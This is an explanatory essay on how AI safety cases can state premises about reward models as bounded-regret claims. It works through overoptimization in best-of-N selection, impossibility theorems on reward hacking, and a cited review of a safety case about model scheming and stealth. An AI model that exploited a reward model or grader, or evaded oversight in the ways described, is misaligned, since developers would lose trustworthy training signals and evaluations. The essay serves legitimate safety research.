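# Stating reward-model safety-case premises as bounded-regret claims

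## Reward models, regret and the premises of a safety case

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a numerical score to an AI system's output. Developers train one because the true reward, the thing they care about, is hard to measure. It takes a person time to check whether an answer is honest or whether a long program does what the user wanted, and sometimes nobody can tell. The reward model stands in for that judgment as often as needed during training.

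A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. The practice comes from heavy industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says it was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. If a developer argues that a system is safe because of how it learned to behave, the conclusion depends on a premise about the reward model, and the wording of that premise matters a great deal.

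### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard route to a reward model. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it on human-written demonstrations so that it follows instructions. Demonstrations are limited, partly because they are expensive to write and partly because nobody can write the single correct example of a polite or harmless answer. Picking the better of two answers is much easier, so developers collect comparisons. In one case from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user's preference for GPT-4's answer is one data point.

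To turn many such choices into a score, developers assume that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. Raters split evenly between two answers with equal rewards. When the rewards differ by 1, raters choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88% of the time. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

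Because the formula contains only differences between scores, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the fit. A score of 7 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A safety claim of the form "the system's average score is above 7" has a problem whether or not the scores are right, because it treats 7 as meaningful on its own.

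### Optimizing against the score

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each prompt, so a language model is a policy. The reference policy is the model before any optimization against the reward model, typically the model produced by fine-tuning on demonstrations.

Developers can push a policy toward high scores by reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward the answers that scored well. As Liu and colleagues explain, the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy:

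$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi$ is the policy in training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the outputs of $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under the reference policy. The coefficient $\tau$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy may move far from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

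Best-of-N is simpler. The developer draws N outputs from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights stay the same, but the selected outputs follow a different distribution from the reference policy's, so best-of-N also yields an optimized policy.

The scores can also come from sources other than human comparisons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), for example, lists reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". Some signals that developers use today are automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. These checks are not learned reward models, but they can go wrong in similar ways.

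### Regret, with three outputs

The expected reward of a policy is its average reward over the prompts it receives and the outputs it gives. Every policy has two of these averages, one in reward-model scores and one in true reward. Regret uses only the true one. It is how far a policy's expected true reward falls below that of some comparator, which has to be named:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparator}}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]$$

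where $r^*$ is the true reward. Since regret is a difference, the arbitrary ten points from before cancel out.

Suppose there is one prompt and the model can give only three answers, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Output | Probability under the reference policy | Reward-model score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: full and correct | 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
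| C: polished and wrong | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The reward model scores A and B exactly right and C badly wrong. This error is plausible because the reference policy hardly ever produces C, so raters would seldom have seen it. The reference policy's expected true reward is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.612, and its expected score is 0.622. Testers who sampled the reference policy's own outputs would therefore find an average error of 0.01. If they drew pairs of outputs and checked the ordering, they would find a mistake in about one pair in fifty, and most people would approve the reward model on these results.

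The table shows the regret of best-of-N against the reference policy and against the best possible policy, which always gives B and earns 0.8.

| N | Expected score | Expected true reward | Regret against always giving B | Regret against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.612 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.798 | 0.739 | 0.061 | −0.127 |
| 16 | 0.830 | 0.681 | 0.119 | −0.069 |
| 64 | 0.895 | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.192 |
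| 256 | 0.985 | 0.061 | 0.739 | 0.551 |

The score rises all the way down the table. True reward also rises at first, but it peaks at six draws and then falls. At 256 draws, the system gives the wrong answer, C, about 92% of the time. Reinforcement learning with no penalty would make it give C every time. This pattern, in which further optimization raises the score but lowers the true reward, is usually called overoptimization.

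The failure in the example came from selection, without carelessness by anyone or any intent by the model to cheat. Keeping the highest-scoring of many draws favors good answers, but it also favors answers that the reward model overrates. With a few draws, the first effect is larger. With hundreds, even a one-in-a-hundred error is nearly certain to appear and be selected. The test correctly measured the reward model's error on the reference policy's outputs, but the optimized policy's outputs had a different distribution.

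This example was constructed so that the worst output has the highest score. If the reward model had given C a score of 0.7, best-of-N would have converged on B and done no harm, even though the reward model would still have been wrong about C by 0.7. How much harm an error does depends on where the misscored output ranks and how strong the search is, and the average error doesn't measure either of these.

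Whether regret is low also depends on the comparator. At 16 draws, the policy does better than the reference policy but clearly worse than the best one. A developer who already has good grounds to trust the reference policy may need only the comparison with that policy. Without such grounds, that comparison shows only that optimization did not make things worse.

Developers treat this as an unsolved problem. Anthropic has written that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance". Reward hacking is the broader term, covering any way of earning reward that the developer did not intend, whether the reward comes from a learned model or a fixed test.

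### What a safety case is made of

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". The paper's illustrative objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer argues otherwise. That argument has to be about outcomes, so showing that the developer followed good practice is not enough.

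In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how claims, arguments and evidence fit together in a safety case about cyberattacks. Claims are statements about the world. The top ones are broad ("the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk"), and the bottom ones are specific enough for evidence to support directly. Arguments are the steps between claims. One common step, decomposition, splits a claim about all cyber risk into separate claims about each kind of attack. Another, substitution, replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that can be measured. For example, "the model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the model failed this set of vulnerability-finding tasks". Substitution always depends on an additional claim, in this case that the tasks are representative of the real world.

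A defeater is a reason that, unless rebutted, removes the support for a claim or a step in the argument. An example is "The tasks were much harder than the ones real attackers face." Goemans and colleagues want developers to include defeaters in the safety case so that readers can see how it might fail.

Their template argues from inability, meaning that the model cannot do the harmful thing. They mention two other routes, control (it cannot do the harmful thing given the safeguards around it) and trustworthiness (it could, but it will consistently behave well). A reward model fits most naturally in an argument from trustworthiness, at the step where its score is substituted for the true reward. The developer wants to claim that the model's answers in deployment are good by the true reward, but can measure only that they score well. To get from the measurement to the claim, the developer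 needs a further premise about the reward model, roughly that *for the outputs this policy produces, the reward model's score is a good enough guide to the true reward*.

The obvious evidence for the side-claim is the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons. The obvious defeater, illustrated in the second table above, is that this accuracy could be high even if the side-claim were false, provided the comparisons came from the reference policy. The substitution in the cyber template is less exposed to this problem, because training does not normally push a model to fail its vulnerability tests. Training does push a model to score well on the reward model, and that pressure makes the score diverge from what it is meant to measure.

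Stating only that a system was trained with human feedback does not fill the gap. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a sample safety case lists reinforcement learning from human feedback under scope, as part of the system description, and no claim in the argument depends on that training having worked.

### Safety cases in late 2026

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, grew rapidly in 2024. Feakins and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda that year, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety frameworks, and that the International AI Safety Report has taken up the idea.

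OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. At the end of that month, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

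The September guidelines come close to the subject of reward models. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, in the Indian Express, developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks, review training datasets by hand as well as with AI agents, and tune graders to penalize models that exploit their test environments. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. These practices are sensible, but a reader who learns that a developer followed all of them still does not know how far true reward might have fallen short.

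Google DeepMind has published a full safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. By their account, DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and enough awareness of its own situation, and that evaluations show Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both. This is an inability argument based on capability tests. The reviewers found it unusually explicit but still found serious defeaters. For example, severe harm does not seem to require stealth. In 2012, a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to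 release the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument as numbered claims. Claim 3.3 is that the training processes behind the models the report covers are somewhat unlikely to have produced unknown pervasive misalignment. Like the claim at issue here, it concerns training, but it covers training as a whole and gives its probability in words.

No published safety case for a deployed frontier system is known to rest its conclusion on a reward model. The closest is probably a research sketch of a safety case built on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Feakins and colleagues criticize frontier AI safety cases for mostly arguing that a system is safe to release because tests on the finished product found nothing wrong, whereas aircraft engineers also argue from their design decisions. A safety case with a premise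 about the reward model would also be arguing from design.

It is hard to word a premise about the reward model that is both true and useful. "The reward model is accurate" is true in the three-output example but offers no protection at 256 draws. "The system stays safe however hard anyone optimizes against this reward model" would offer all the protection a developer could want, but impossibility theorems rule it out. The example does support a claim between these two: with at most 26 draws from this reference policy, expected true reward does not fall below the reference policy's own. This claim is true and useful, but anyone can check it only because the first table lists the true reward of every output, even one that turns up once in a hundred draws. A developer with a real system does not have these values and needs a premise that can be defended without them.

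## What the impossibility theorems defeat

The strongest premise a developer could want about a reward model is that raising its score never lowers true reward. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected score and $J^*(\pi)$ for its expected true reward. The premise is then that, for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J^*(\pi') \ge J^*(\pi)$$

If this were true, a safety case would not have to describe the training run. The developer could train for as long as it liked, and customers could run best-of-N on the finished model with any N, without true reward ever dropping.

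One pair of policies that breaks the rule is enough to defeat it, and the three-output example contains many such pairs. For instance, moving one percentage point of the reference policy's probability from A (short and correct) to C (polished and wrong) raises the expected score from 0.622 to 0.627 but lowers expected true reward from 0.612 to 0.607. That reward model has an obvious flaw, but the impossibility theorems matter because they cover nearly every reward model, including very good ones.

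### Hackable pairs and the cleaning robot

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the two are unhackable. A tie under one of them doesn't count as disagreement, so a trivial reward function, which gives every policy the same value, is unhackable with respect to any other. Equivalent reward functions, which order all policies identically, are also unhackable. Neither case helps a developer much. The developer hopes for a proxy between these two cases, coarser than the true reward but still safe to optimize.

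Such proxies do exist in simple settings. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and it earns a separate reward for each room. The table lists the rewards in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Closest comparison | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) against kitchen alone (proxy 0, true 1) | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) against bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) | Yes |
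| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) against kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 2) | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) against kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3) | Yes |

Leaving out one room is safe, but not two. Treating the rooms as equal is safe unless the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined. A designer who didn't know the true rewards exactly would struggle to tell the safe rows from the unsafe ones.

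The safe rows also depend on the robot being deterministic, meaning that it either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, then under the first row, cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.6. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. The pair of rewards is now hackable, because switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The random case applies to language models because they normally sample their outputs.

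### Why randomness is enough

The general proof rests on visit counts. A policy's visit counts record how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the visit count. For a model that gives one answer to one prompt, the visit counts are simply the probabilities of the possible answers.

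Each policy is therefore a point in space, and each reward function has a direction in which value increases. Policies of equal value lie on a flat surface at right angles to that direction. If a policy has some room to move in every direction, each of the two reward functions has an equal-value surface passing through it. If these surfaces differ, they cross, and between them lies a wedge where one value is higher than at the starting policy and the other is lower. Any policy in the wedge forms a misordered pair with the starting policy. There is no wedge only if the surfaces coincide, in which case the two reward functions rank policies either identically or in exact reverse, and the reverse case is hackable. Because value is linear in visit counts, agreement in one small neighborhood extends to the whole set.

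Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if a policy set contains an open set, meaning one where each policy can be varied slightly in any direction without leaving the set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, but it assumes nothing about how the environment behaves.

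The open set can be tiny. The set of all policies within any positive margin of the best one contains an open set, so excluding bad policies that no sensible algorithm would learn does not avoid the result. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains one, as does the set of policies within a small KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every output some probability. Staying close to the reference policy therefore does not make "never" true, as moving a single percentage point from A to C showed.

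### Finite policy sets, and world models

This does not automatically apply to neural networks. There are far more possible long answers than a network has weights, so adjusting the weights cannot move the policy in every direction, and the set of policies a network can express need not contain an open set. On a digital computer, a network can express only finitely many policies.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of policies, every reward function has another that is non-trivial, not equivalent to it and unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs a condition missing from the original statement, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, a proxy that agrees is equivalent, one that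 reverses the ranking is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial. With three policies whose visit counts are not on one line, a proxy can tie two of them and still rank the third correctly. The correction is minor, as the paper says, because any realistic set of policies meets the condition.

The positive result guarantees that some unhackable partner for the true reward exists, but not that a developer's trained reward model is one. The proof gradually turns the true reward's direction until the first pair of policies ties. If the policy set is huge and many policies have almost equal value, that tie should come after a very slight turn, so the partner found this way would be nearly identical to the true reward.

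*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves an impossibility theorem for world models, which are learned predictions of how an environment responds to actions. Developers use them to train agents in simulation. Two world models are exploitable if, for the same reward function, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The earlier proof does not carry over because value isn't linear in the environment's transition probabilities. The new proof instead compares the directions in which the two values increase. If these differ at some policy, then some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. It follows that on any policy set containing an open set, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of world models is exploitable. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 is a special case of this result. A developer who trains an agent in simulation with a learned reward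 model therefore relies on two imperfect models, neither of which supports the unrestricted claim.

For finite sets, the paper finds no counterpart to the positive result and describes exploitation as persisting. However, its counterexample contains no exploitable model, because every possible world model ranks the three policies in the same order. For the same reason, no intermediate kind of model exists.

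### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, approach the problem from economics. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom modeled employees who shift effort toward the parts of a job that their employer measures. Wang and Huang put an AI agent in the employee's place and begin with five axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
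- The evaluation system captures fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources to allocate.
- When the agent has several tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

They conclude from the first four that the agent puts no more than the ideal effort into any unmeasured dimension, and generally less, so the total value of its work falls short of the best achievable. They call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

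Real systems meet the first and fourth axioms. They also meet the third, since training would otherwise have no effect. But the proof needs a stronger assumption, stated separately, that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of qualities, with a share $\lambda$ of its motivation coming from the evaluation and the rest from the developer's real aims. A model partway through training may not behave this way. Wang and Huang suggest a way to test the assumption but leave the experiments to future work.

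The second axiom is the most doubtful. Wang and Huang count a reward model that outputs a single score as covering one dimension, however many qualities go into the score. But in their model the developer's objective is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. A reward model that computed exactly this sum would cover one dimension by their count, yet an agent that maximized it would reach the ideal allocation. The distortion comes from leaving qualities out or weighting them wrongly, not from the score being one number. Actual reward models surely do both, because raters overlook things. The conclusion is therefore likely to hold for real systems, but for empirical reasons rather than because of an undeniable axiom.

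Even where the theorem holds, it does not show how large the loss is. Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, the reward model measures only one, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the agent loses about 0.14% of the achievable value. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, it loses about 23%. The theorem covers both cases. (The loss can be zero if the unmeasured quality matters so little that the ideal allocation would ignore it too.) The theorem also compares the agent with the best possible allocation, so an agent could fall short of that and still do much better than the reference policy.

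The fifth axiom leads to a further claim that evaluation coverage shrinks toward zero as agents gain tools, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. If one pair of tools in ten interacts and evaluators cover one dimension per tool, coverage is at most 69% with 10 tools and 17% with 100. The decline toward zero depends on the share of interacting pairs staying constant. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of dimensions grows roughly in line with the number of tools, and coverage need not approach zero. Coverage also counts all dimensions equally, regardless of how much each one matters. Still, coverage seems likely to fall as agents gain tools, and a developer who adds tools without extending its evaluations should expect the reward model to miss more.

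### Some pair of policies, somewhere

The unrestricted claim covers all pairs of policies, so a theorem can defeat it by showing that one pair violates it. A safety case depends on the narrower question of whether a particular training run produces a policy worse than the reference policy it started from, and by how much. Skalse and colleagues draw this distinction when they write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and co-authors (2022), in which optimizing deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

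Some misordered pairs are harmless because training doesn't move the policy toward them. A policy with a low score and a high true reward breaks the rule as much as one with a high score and a low true reward, but a search for high scores is unlikely to select it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related point about policy gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. If outputs that the network represents similarly also get similar scores, an output that scores below the policy's initial average generally doesn't become more likely, so an error in its score is usually benign. In the three-output example, the initial average is 0.622. If the reward model had given C a score of 0.6, the error would have been 0.6, but training would probably not have made C more likely.

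Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the earlier definition is too restrictive and propose one that replaces "some pair" with a named pair. For them, a proxy has to correlate with true reward on the behavior of a base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. The two definitions give different results in the variant of the three-output example where C scores 0.7. That reward model wrongly ranks "always C" above "always A", so it is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. But full optimization leads to "always B", which beats the reference policy, so it is not hackable in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. Learned proxies can meet the second standard, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy does.

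None of this makes hacking unlikely, because optimization selects for outputs that the reward model overrates. Laidlaw and colleagues optimized proxies in four realistic settings (traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose regulation and human feedback for a language model). In all four, the correlation between proxy and true reward broke down, and true reward fell below the base policy's.

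The closest thing to a theorem about the size of the loss comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They assume an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the proxy exactly. They also assume that the true reward of each outcome is an independent draw, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. To keep expected true reward above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the proxy must then carry at least this much information about the true reward:

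$$\frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the best chance a capable agent has, on average over environments, of bringing about any particular outcome. The number $v$ is roughly the true reward from optimizing an unrelated objective, and $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. If the threshold is 0.5, $v = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-9}$, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. That is only 290 megabytes, but a human comparison carries at most one bit, so raters would need to make over two billion comparisons unless pretraining had already supplied much of the information. Marklund and colleagues get figures as high as billions of terabytes by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify a single outcome.

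This result is much stronger than the existence of one misordered pair, and it requires correspondingly strong assumptions. Real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones. The paper partly allows for this by grouping outcomes that share a reward, and argues that the bound would often stay large. Real training also stops well short of exact maximization, and the paper's third theorem shows that this can change the result. For any limit on how much information the proxy carries, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive level of optimization pressure together beat the best policy that uses no information. The theorem again shows only that such a combination exists, so a developer cannot use it to determine how hard to optimize a particular reward model.

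### Replies open to a safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that developers either refute a defeater, or sustain it and change the argument or the system. Developers cannot realistically refute the theorems that defeat the unrestricted claim, so the argument has to change.

One option is to restrict the claim to a smaller set of policies. Barrett and colleagues gave similar advice about DeepMind's safety case, which made a claim about severe harm in general but argued only about harm through scheming in one internal setting. They recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other pathways. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit either the possible policies or the optimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) limits the optimization. It traces an optimizer's path through the space of visit counts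 and gives an algorithm for stopping early.

How much a restriction achieves depends on its kind. A developer with 20 saved versions of a model could measure the true reward of each and check the reward model's ordering of all 190 pairs. The claim would then be well supported, but the developer would no longer need the reward model to choose among the versions. A limit on divergence from the reference policy leaves misordered pairs in the set, but it can keep the reversals small unless the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

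The main objection to this reply is that a restriction can't rescue the claim if nobody can verify it. "The claim holds for policies that do not exploit the reward model" is true but useless, because checking whether a policy exploits the reward model requires the knowledge of true reward that the developer lacks. The defeater now applies to the claim about the policy set instead of the claim about the reward model. This objection seems right, and it favors limits on things the developer controls or can compute, such as the number of draws or the probabilities that the two policies give to the same output. Even those limits can be exceeded after release. If a developer releases a system that uses best-of-16, and a customer draws 16 of its answers and keeps the best by the same reward model, together they have run best-of-256. In the three-output example, this lowers true reward from 0.681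 to 0.061, even though each of them stayed at 16.

A safety case can also accept reversals up to a stated size. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a pair as evidence of hacking only if the true values differ by more than some $\varepsilon$. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out a version for world models, in which a reversal counts only if both models show a gap above $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal occurs as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

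$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in the world model's predicted probabilities. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the horizon is 11 steps, and cutting the error to 0.0001 extends it to 101. A safety case would have to word this carefully. Because both gaps must exceed $\varepsilon$, true value can fall by more than $\varepsilon$ where the world model shows a near tie. The error bound in the proof limits that fall to $2\varepsilon$, which is the figure a developer should quote.

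*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot cause egregious harm and average behavior is what matters, from high-stakes settings, where a single action can cause such harm. A limit on average loss fits low-stakes settings directly. It also requires more of the developer than the unrestricted claim seemed to, because the developer has to supply a number that holds for the outputs the optimized policy produces. A bounded-regret premise sets such a limit and adds verifiable restrictions to keep the number small.

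Finally, the developer can drop the premise. Skalse and colleagues lean this way, advising developers to treat reward learning as a way to produce a policy in a controlled setting and to validate that policy before deployment. The safety case then rests on direct evidence about the finished system, so the theorems no longer block it. But training has selected the system's outputs for looking good to a judge, and if the people validating it share the original raters' blind spots, they will approve C just as the reward model did. Dropping the premise is the better choice if they can reliably tell C from B and can check enough outputs to catch rare failures. Otherwise, the safety case still needs some claim about how far the score can mislead.

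## The form of a bounded-regret premise

A premise about regret has to name whatever could make it false. In full, a bounded-regret premise looks like this:

> If the reward model's error spread is at most $\sigma$ on distribution $Q$, then, with confidence $1-\delta$, any policy that procedure $P$ produces within optimization budget $B$ and that diverges from the reference policy by at most $c$ has expected true reward at most $\varepsilon$ below the comparator's on prompts from distribution $D$.

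The reward model's error is the score it gives an output minus the output's true reward, and the error spread is the standard deviation of that error. $Q$ is the distribution on which the developer checked the reward model. In the simplest case, $Q$ is the distribution of the reference policy's answers to prompts from $D$.

Reinforcement learning researchers have used a shorter version of this premise for years. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) requires a new policy to perform at most $\zeta$ worse than a baseline, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The uncertainty in that paper is about how the environment responds to actions, while in a reward-model premise it is about the reward. The extra slots in the reward-model premise limit how wrong the reward model can be and how far a policy can move to exploit it.

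The three-output example can fill the slots. Over the reference policy's outputs, the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, because its only error, of 1 on C, turns up once in a hundred draws. Suppose from now on that the developer knows these two spreads but not the true reward of each output, and selects outputs by best-of-N. With three draws, the premise could read:

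> For this prompt, if the error spread on the reference policy's outputs is at most 0.10, then with 95% confidence, picking the highest-scoring of at most three draws gives an expected true reward at most 0.10 below the reference policy's. The three-draw limit keeps the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy below 1.

### What proof supports and what measurement supports

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish two kinds of step in a safety argument. A reasoning step combines several claims to support a broader one, and an evidential step uses an observation to support a claim directly. They want reasoning steps to be deductive, so that the narrower claims guarantee the broader one, with any extra assumption stated as a side condition.

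A bounded-regret premise divides in the same way. A few lines of algebra prove the conditional "if the error spread is at most 0.10 and the divergence is at most 1, regret is at most 0.10" for every reward model and every policy whose score hasn't fallen. The claim that this reward model's error spread is at most 0.10 is empirical, and only measurement can support it.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also combines proof and measurement. It calls for a proof that the debate protocol approximates an ideal but impractical way of finding the truth, and for trial debates to show that human judges have little systematic error. The sketch treats each claim as true or false, but recommends that a real safety case use probabilities. In a bounded-regret premise, the probability applies to the measured conditions. A developer who is 97.5% confident of each of two conditions can be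 at least 95% confident of both, and relying on the proof does not lower that confidence.

To defeat the conditional, a critic would need to find an error in the algebra or a missing side condition. One easily missed condition is that the reference policy must give nonzero probability to every output the optimized policy can produce. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some claims make no sense until an assumption holds, as $x/y$ needs $y \neq 0$. The divergence contains the optimized policy's probability for an output divided by the reference policy's, so if the condition fails, the divergence is infinite and the bound is vacuous. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) look for the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation between proxy and true reward. They find that this reward can be arbitrarily bad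 in regions the reference policy never visits. Plain sampling from a language model gives every output some probability, but many deployed samplers cut off unlikely tokens, which gives some outputs zero probability.

The measured conditions are open to more ordinary doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether the evidence is much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Held-out accuracy does badly on this test. On 500 random pairs of the reference policy's outputs, a tester would expect about ten ordering mistakes from the reward model that gives C a score of 1.0 and about six from the harmless variant that gives it 0.7. Those counts are too close to tell the models apart reliably, although strong search ends at C with the first and at B with the second. Estimating the error spread directly is a better test, but rare errors make this hard too. A developer who checks 100 outputs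 has a 37% chance of seeing no C and measuring a spread of zero.

### Choosing the comparator

The comparator largely determines whether the premise is about safety or usefulness. The table gives four comparators for the three-output example, the last of which is a number the developer picks.

| Comparator | Expected true reward | What low regret against it means |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.612 | Optimization did little or no harm |
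| Best policy with a chi-squared divergence of at most 1 | 0.763 | The developer got most of what the limit allows |
| Unrestricted optimum (always B) | 0.800 | The policy is close to the best possible |
| Absolute floor | 0.550 (chosen) | Outputs are good enough on average |

Safety claims usually use the reference policy as the comparator. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a policy safe if it is guaranteed to do at least as well as a baseline, such as the policy a company already uses. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) applies the idea to each safety property separately, requiring the tuned model to beat the reference model by a set margin, as scored by learned safety models.

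The standard test compares a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's value with an optimistic estimate of the old one's. When uncertainty is large, even the old policy can fail this test when compared with itself. If the developer knew the old policy's value only to within 0.05 either way, its pessimistic estimate would be 0.10 below its optimistic one. Petrik and colleagues instead evaluate both policies under the same assumption about the world, choosing the one that makes the new policy look worst relative to the old. Errors that affect both policies equally then cancel.

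If the reference policy gives dangerous instructions in 3% of its answers, an optimized policy with zero regret may do the same. A safety case therefore usually needs an absolute floor too. The developer can get one by measuring the reference policy's true reward and subtracting $\varepsilon$. In the example, this gives 0.612 − 0.10 = 0.512. To support the floor of 0.55 in the table, the developer must reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.062.

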